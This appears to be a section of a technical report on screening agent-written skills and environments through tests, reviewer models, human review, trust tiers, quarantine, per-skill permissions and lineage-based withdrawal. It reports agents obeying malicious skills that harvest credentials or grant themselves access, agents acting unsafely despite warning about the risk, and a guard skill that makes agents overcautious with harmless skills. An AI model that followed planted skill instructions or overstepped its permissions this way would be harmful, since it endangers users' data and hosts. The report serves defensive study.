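OMNI-EPIC's Task 19, in which the success check measures the robot's position instead of the cube's, would pass both a scan and a trial run. A test could reveal the fault by putting the robot in the target zone and leaving the cube outside, a case in which the check should return false. Every success check should be tested on at least one situation that it should reject. In Task 76, for example, a test could have the robot touch a brick and drive away, to show whether the code still counts the brick as picked up.

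The model that wrote the environment is a poor choice to write these tests because it may misinterpret the task the same way twice, as it did in Task 19. A person or another model could write them from the English description, without seeing the code.

Tests for a skill library should also cover tasks other than the one each skill was written for. In the system Shang and colleagues built, a new skill starts in a "cold" store, where the agent cannot see it. To leave, it must have the right format, must not lower the agent's success on 14 separate tasks, and must pass a model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. The system then adds a skill to the agent's prompt only if it improves results in combination with the skills already chosen.

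With this review, the agent solved 72% of the 50 tasks after five rounds. The researchers also removed one check at a time.

| Version after five rounds | Tasks solved | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review by a model | 68% | 40 |
| No test of skills in combination | 64% | 58 |
| No test on separate tasks | 62% | 45 |
| No review at all | 50% | 179 |

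The two tests of behaviour appear to matter most, though a difference of two percentage points is only one task. The model also derived the skills from these same 50 tasks. On 200 simpler shell tasks from another benchmark, the agent solved 69.0% with the reviewed skills and 65.5% with the unreviewed ones, a much smaller gap. These results are still direct evidence that review before storage can improve a library. They don't show that the review would protect a host, since a skill that helps an agent solve more tasks can also leave a timer running.

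### Review by a second model

A language model can read every program and consider whether an operation makes sense for the task. Its findings depend partly on the operator's instructions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused in only 7.28% of cases. When the prompt told it to assess the project's safety first, it refused in 69.0%. OMNI-EPIC's interest check contains no such instruction, so its approval is very weak evidence of safety.

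Models can also find many faults in their own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this on 89 programs that an automatic logic tool had proved vulnerable. When each model was asked to review its own code for vulnerabilities, the models flagged 70 of the programs and missed 19 (21.3%). However, the test included no secure programs, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

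*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides a harder test, in which ten models reviewed pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same request. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the incorrect programs, and the other three, which were stricter, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The models told the two programs apart in only 4–19% of the pairs. The incorrect programs were wrong rather than harmful, and a reviewer might do better with a narrower question, such as whether a program writes outside its folder. Still, an operator should measure both a reviewer's false alarms and its misses before relying on it.

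A reviewer can also make code worse if it is allowed to edit. In one case from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewing model replaced a correct part of a program with a version that failed hidden tests. The reviewer should therefore only accept or reject code, or the system should treat any version the reviewer edits as a new program and repeat every check.

### Review by a person

A human reviewer can check whether a program needs everything it uses. For example, a reviewer who knows that a skill is supposed to mine three logs would probably question a line that writes to the disk. Reviewers can also notice when a task description is unreasonable, which a test based on that description cannot reveal.

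But people have little time and make mistakes, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with faulty environments. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless Minecraft skills may well approve the next one without reading it properly.

Some evidence suggests that human curation improves skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, reports results from SkillsBench, a benchmark with 86 tasks. Curated skills raised the average share of tasks solved from 24.3% to 40.6%, while skills the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of review, because the two sets of skills also came from different sources.

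### How misses add up

Even a good review can fail over a long run. Suppose a share *d* of the generated programs is harmful, and review misses a share *m* of the harmful ones. Each program then has a probability *dm* of being harmful and getting through. The chance that at least one of *N* programs gets through is

1 − (1 − *dm*)^*N*.

The table uses *d* = 0.1%, or one harmful program in a thousand. The rates are illustrative, not measurements of any of these systems.

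| Programs | Review misses 1% | Review misses 10% | Review misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 64,000 | 47% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The first row is about the size of OMNI-EPIC's long run, and the last is the number of deduction and abduction programs in a full Absolute Zero run. A review that misses a tenth of harmful programs might be acceptable for OMNI-EPIC, but in Absolute Zero it would let through about six harmful programs on average.

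The value of *d* depends on what counts as harmful. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) filtered 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces. They classed 161 (about 0.09%) as obviously malicious and another 1,618 (0.9%) as risky in certain contexts. Strangers wrote these skills, so the figures are not estimates for a learning agent, but they show that a broader definition can raise *d* about tenfold. With *d* = 1% and *m* = 10%, the chance for 200 programs rises from 2% to 18%.

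The formula also assumes that the programs are independent, which is not true when they share copied code. If ten skills contain the same faulty line, a reviewer that misses it once will probably miss it ten times. For the same average rates, copying makes a run somewhat more likely to contain no admitted faults, but a run that does contain one may contain many.

When the same model writes and reviews programs, *m* may be much higher for its own programs than for the programs used to measure *m*. A model that includes a debugging timer because it treats the timer as normal may approve it for the same reason. If *m* rises from 10% to 50%, the chance for 200 programs rises from 2% to 10%.

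Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers that each miss 10% of faulty programs would together miss 1%, which would reduce the chance of storing at least one faulty program out of 10,000 reviewed from 63% to 10%. If both miss the same programs, the chance stays at 63%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

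*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of separate reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%. A repeated review can therefore find something new, but an operator shouldn't multiply the miss rates as if the reviews were independent. A model from another developer is probably a better second reviewer. A recorded trial run may be better still, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the fault.

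### Trust tiers

Admission need not be a single decision to trust a program completely. Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers, each giving a skill more influence.

| Tier | What the agent may do with the skill |
|---|---|
| 1. Metadata only | Read its name and description |
| 2. Instruction access | Load its instructions into the prompt |
| 3. Supervised execution | Run it in a constrained sandbox or with a user's approval for each action |
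| 4. Autonomous execution | Run it without approving each action, within preset permissions and under monitoring |

Untrusted skills start in tier 1. To move up, a skill needs a verified origin and an explicit decision. The surrounding software has to enforce this, regardless of the skill's own description. A skill that behaves reliably over several uses in tier 3 may move to tier 4, and a single safety violation moves it down again. Jiang and colleagues also recommend signing skills, auditing the other skills and services they depend on, and locking the version in use so that an update cannot change a skill unnoticed. They have not tested the scheme.

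From the first round, Voyager runs every new skill without approval, as in tier 4, but it has neither the permissions nor the monitoring that tier 4 requires. Tier 2 also carries risk, because GPT-4 can copy a fault from a skill it has only read.

The promotion rule needs more detail before anyone can apply it. A skill that misbehaves in 1% of uses has an 82% chance of completing 20 uses without a violation. Twenty uses in the same Minecraft forest would also reveal little about what the skill does in a cave. A sensible rule would require varied conditions as well as a minimum number of uses without a violation, and would keep the skill sandboxed after promotion.

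### OpenSkillRisk

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents can avoid harm after a risky skill has reached them. They selected 263 skills from the marketplaces, 139 of them malicious and 124 risky only in some contexts. One malicious skill was supposed to help set up monitoring software but instructed the agent to collect passwords and keys. A context-dependent skill sent documents to an outside service, which might be fine for public documents but not for a company's internal ones.

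The researchers paired each skill with a harmless request and built a sandbox with invented files and credentials. Local stand-ins replaced outside services and recorded what the agent tried to do, so an unsafe attempt counted even though no data left the sandbox. A language model then judged the agent's responses and these records. The same method would suit a trial run before a skill is stored.

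The fifteen tested combinations of agent software and model carried out unsafe actions in 17% to 53% of cases, although their prompt included an instruction to put the user's goal before a skill's instructions and a warning that skills might contain hidden risks. The unsafe rate averaged 22.0% for the malicious skills and 35.6% for the context-dependent ones. Agents had particular difficulty with skills that changed how the agents made decisions or that gave themselves new access rights, and followed about half of each kind.

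Agents sometimes acted unsafely even when they noticed the risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned about the risk in 73% of cases and acted unsafely in 27%. In 8% of cases it did both, sometimes warning only after it had done the damage.

The researchers also wrote a "guard" skill with instructions for recognising such risks. Agents' unsafe rates fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points when they could choose whether to load it, and by 11 to 21 points when the researchers loaded it in advance. With the guard loaded in advance, however, agents were overcautious with 22.5% of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional. The guard may help less elsewhere, because the researchers based it on the same categories of attack that they used in the test.

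### What this means for self-written skills

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose risky skills, many of which seem designed to deceive, so the 17% to 53% range is not an estimate of how often an agent's own skills are dangerous. An agent that writes its own skills is more likely to make honest mistakes.

The agents in the test could also refuse, since most of the malicious skills were only written instructions that a model had to read and carry out. When one Voyager skill calls another, the JavaScript interpreter runs the code directly, without a model reading it again. A model's caution when a skill is used therefore offers little protection against a stored program. Agents may also trust their own skills more than a stranger's, though OpenSkillRisk did not test this.

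The context-dependent cases are more relevant because an agent can write a skill that works well for one task and later use it where it is unsafe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested this with eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool for something harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. The second task was similar but contained a hazard, such as an archive with a file path that led outside the folder.

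On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 24–48% of cases, depending on the model, the stored tool was vulnerable. In another 20–40%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Each pair of tasks targeted a known type of vulnerability, so these rates would be lower in ordinary use. Still, agents can create risks for themselves without any malicious author, and some of those risks appear only when an agent uses a tool for a new task. The researchers recommend running a static scan before storing a tool and having a model review the tool each time it is reused in a new context, but they did not test either measure.

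### Quarantine and permissions

A review can start by quarantining each new program. The system keeps the program and its test results, but later programs cannot call it, and the model doesn't receive it as an example. If the program is an environment, no robot or language model trains in it during quarantine. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, calls the boundary between candidate and admitted skills the most important one in a skill's life.

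Shang and colleagues tested quarantine experimentally with their cold store, at least for written skills. In the second round, the agent with reviewed skills was only two percentage points behind the agent that received everything, and by the fourth it was well ahead. Wu and colleagues give a mathematical proof in support of a similar arrangement for code, in which a curator signs each skill before agents can retrieve it. The proof concerns the spread of faults from unsigned skills, so it doesn't cover cases where the curator signs a faulty one.

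On release, each skill should receive only the permissions it needs. For the skill that mines three oak logs, they might look like this:

```text
game:        move, mine, send chat (no commands starting with "/")
files:       none
network:     none
time limit:  2 minutes
on return:   stop everything the skill started
```

The sandbox has to enforce these rules. They would block the forgotten timer's log file, stop the timer, and prevent the skill from giving the character a diamond by chat command. A skill that calls another skill with permission to write files should list that permission too, so that a reviewer can see what the two can do together. Operators can test whether a sandbox enforces its limits, as Rabin and colleagues did. Running an open-ended learning agent with per-skill permissions is still a proposal.

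Permissions also help reviewers decide which skills to read. If a run produces 10,000 skills and each takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 833 hours. If 2% of the skills request a permission that no similar skill has, a person could review those 200 in about 17 hours. Skills that need only ordinary game commands would go through the automatic checks. This plan is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment, and it works only if the ordinary permissions are narrow. A fault like the one in Task 19 needs no unusual permission, so a person should also read a random sample of the other skills, partly to find out what the automatic checks miss.

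### Lineage and withdrawal

Some faults will still get through review, so the operator needs to be able to find and withdraw faulty skills later. This requires a record of each skill's lineage, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. The record should also include the skill's permissions, its test results and why it was admitted.

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) recommends keeping the runs that supported a skill, the runs that contradicted it, and the exact changes made to it, because once a bad skill guides later agents, their runs may repeat its behaviour and appear to confirm it. A hundred successful uses are weak evidence if the skill shaped what the agents tried. Running some of the tasks without the skill would give a fairer comparison.

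Withdrawing a skill and everything derived from it requires a careful definition of "derived". Voyager gives the model five old skills for each new program. If all five count as parents, a new skill may have 5 parents, 25 grandparents and 125 great-grandparents, so one early fault could force the withdrawal of much of the library. A more workable rule would withdraw only skills that call the faulty one or contain code copied from it. Skills that merely had the faulty one in their prompt would return to quarantine and repeat the tests.

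Shang and colleagues tried removing harmful skills from the library that had grown without review. The agent's success had fallen by 12.3 percentage points from its peak. Removing the eight harmful skills they had identified recovered 1.7 points, and also removing the skills derived from those eight recovered 6.7 in total. The first gain is less than one of the 50 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result supports recording which skills each new skill is derived from. It also suggests that removing harmful skills later is a poor substitute for reviewing skills before they are stored.

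They conclude that no later cleanup can restore the earlier state, but this is too strong for a library of written skills used by a model whose weights don't change. An operator who had saved the 105 skills from the third round could reload them, but would lose the useful skills from the two later rounds. Regular copies of the whole library take few resources and provide a fallback when the lineage record is incomplete.

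Restoring the library is not enough if a network has already trained on its contents. In OMNI-EPIC, a robot trained in a faulty environment can pass on the behavior it learned there to later robots that start from its network. In Absolute Zero, training on the practice tasks changes the language model itself. The operator of either system would also need saved copies of the networks, with a record of which environments or tasks each had trained on.
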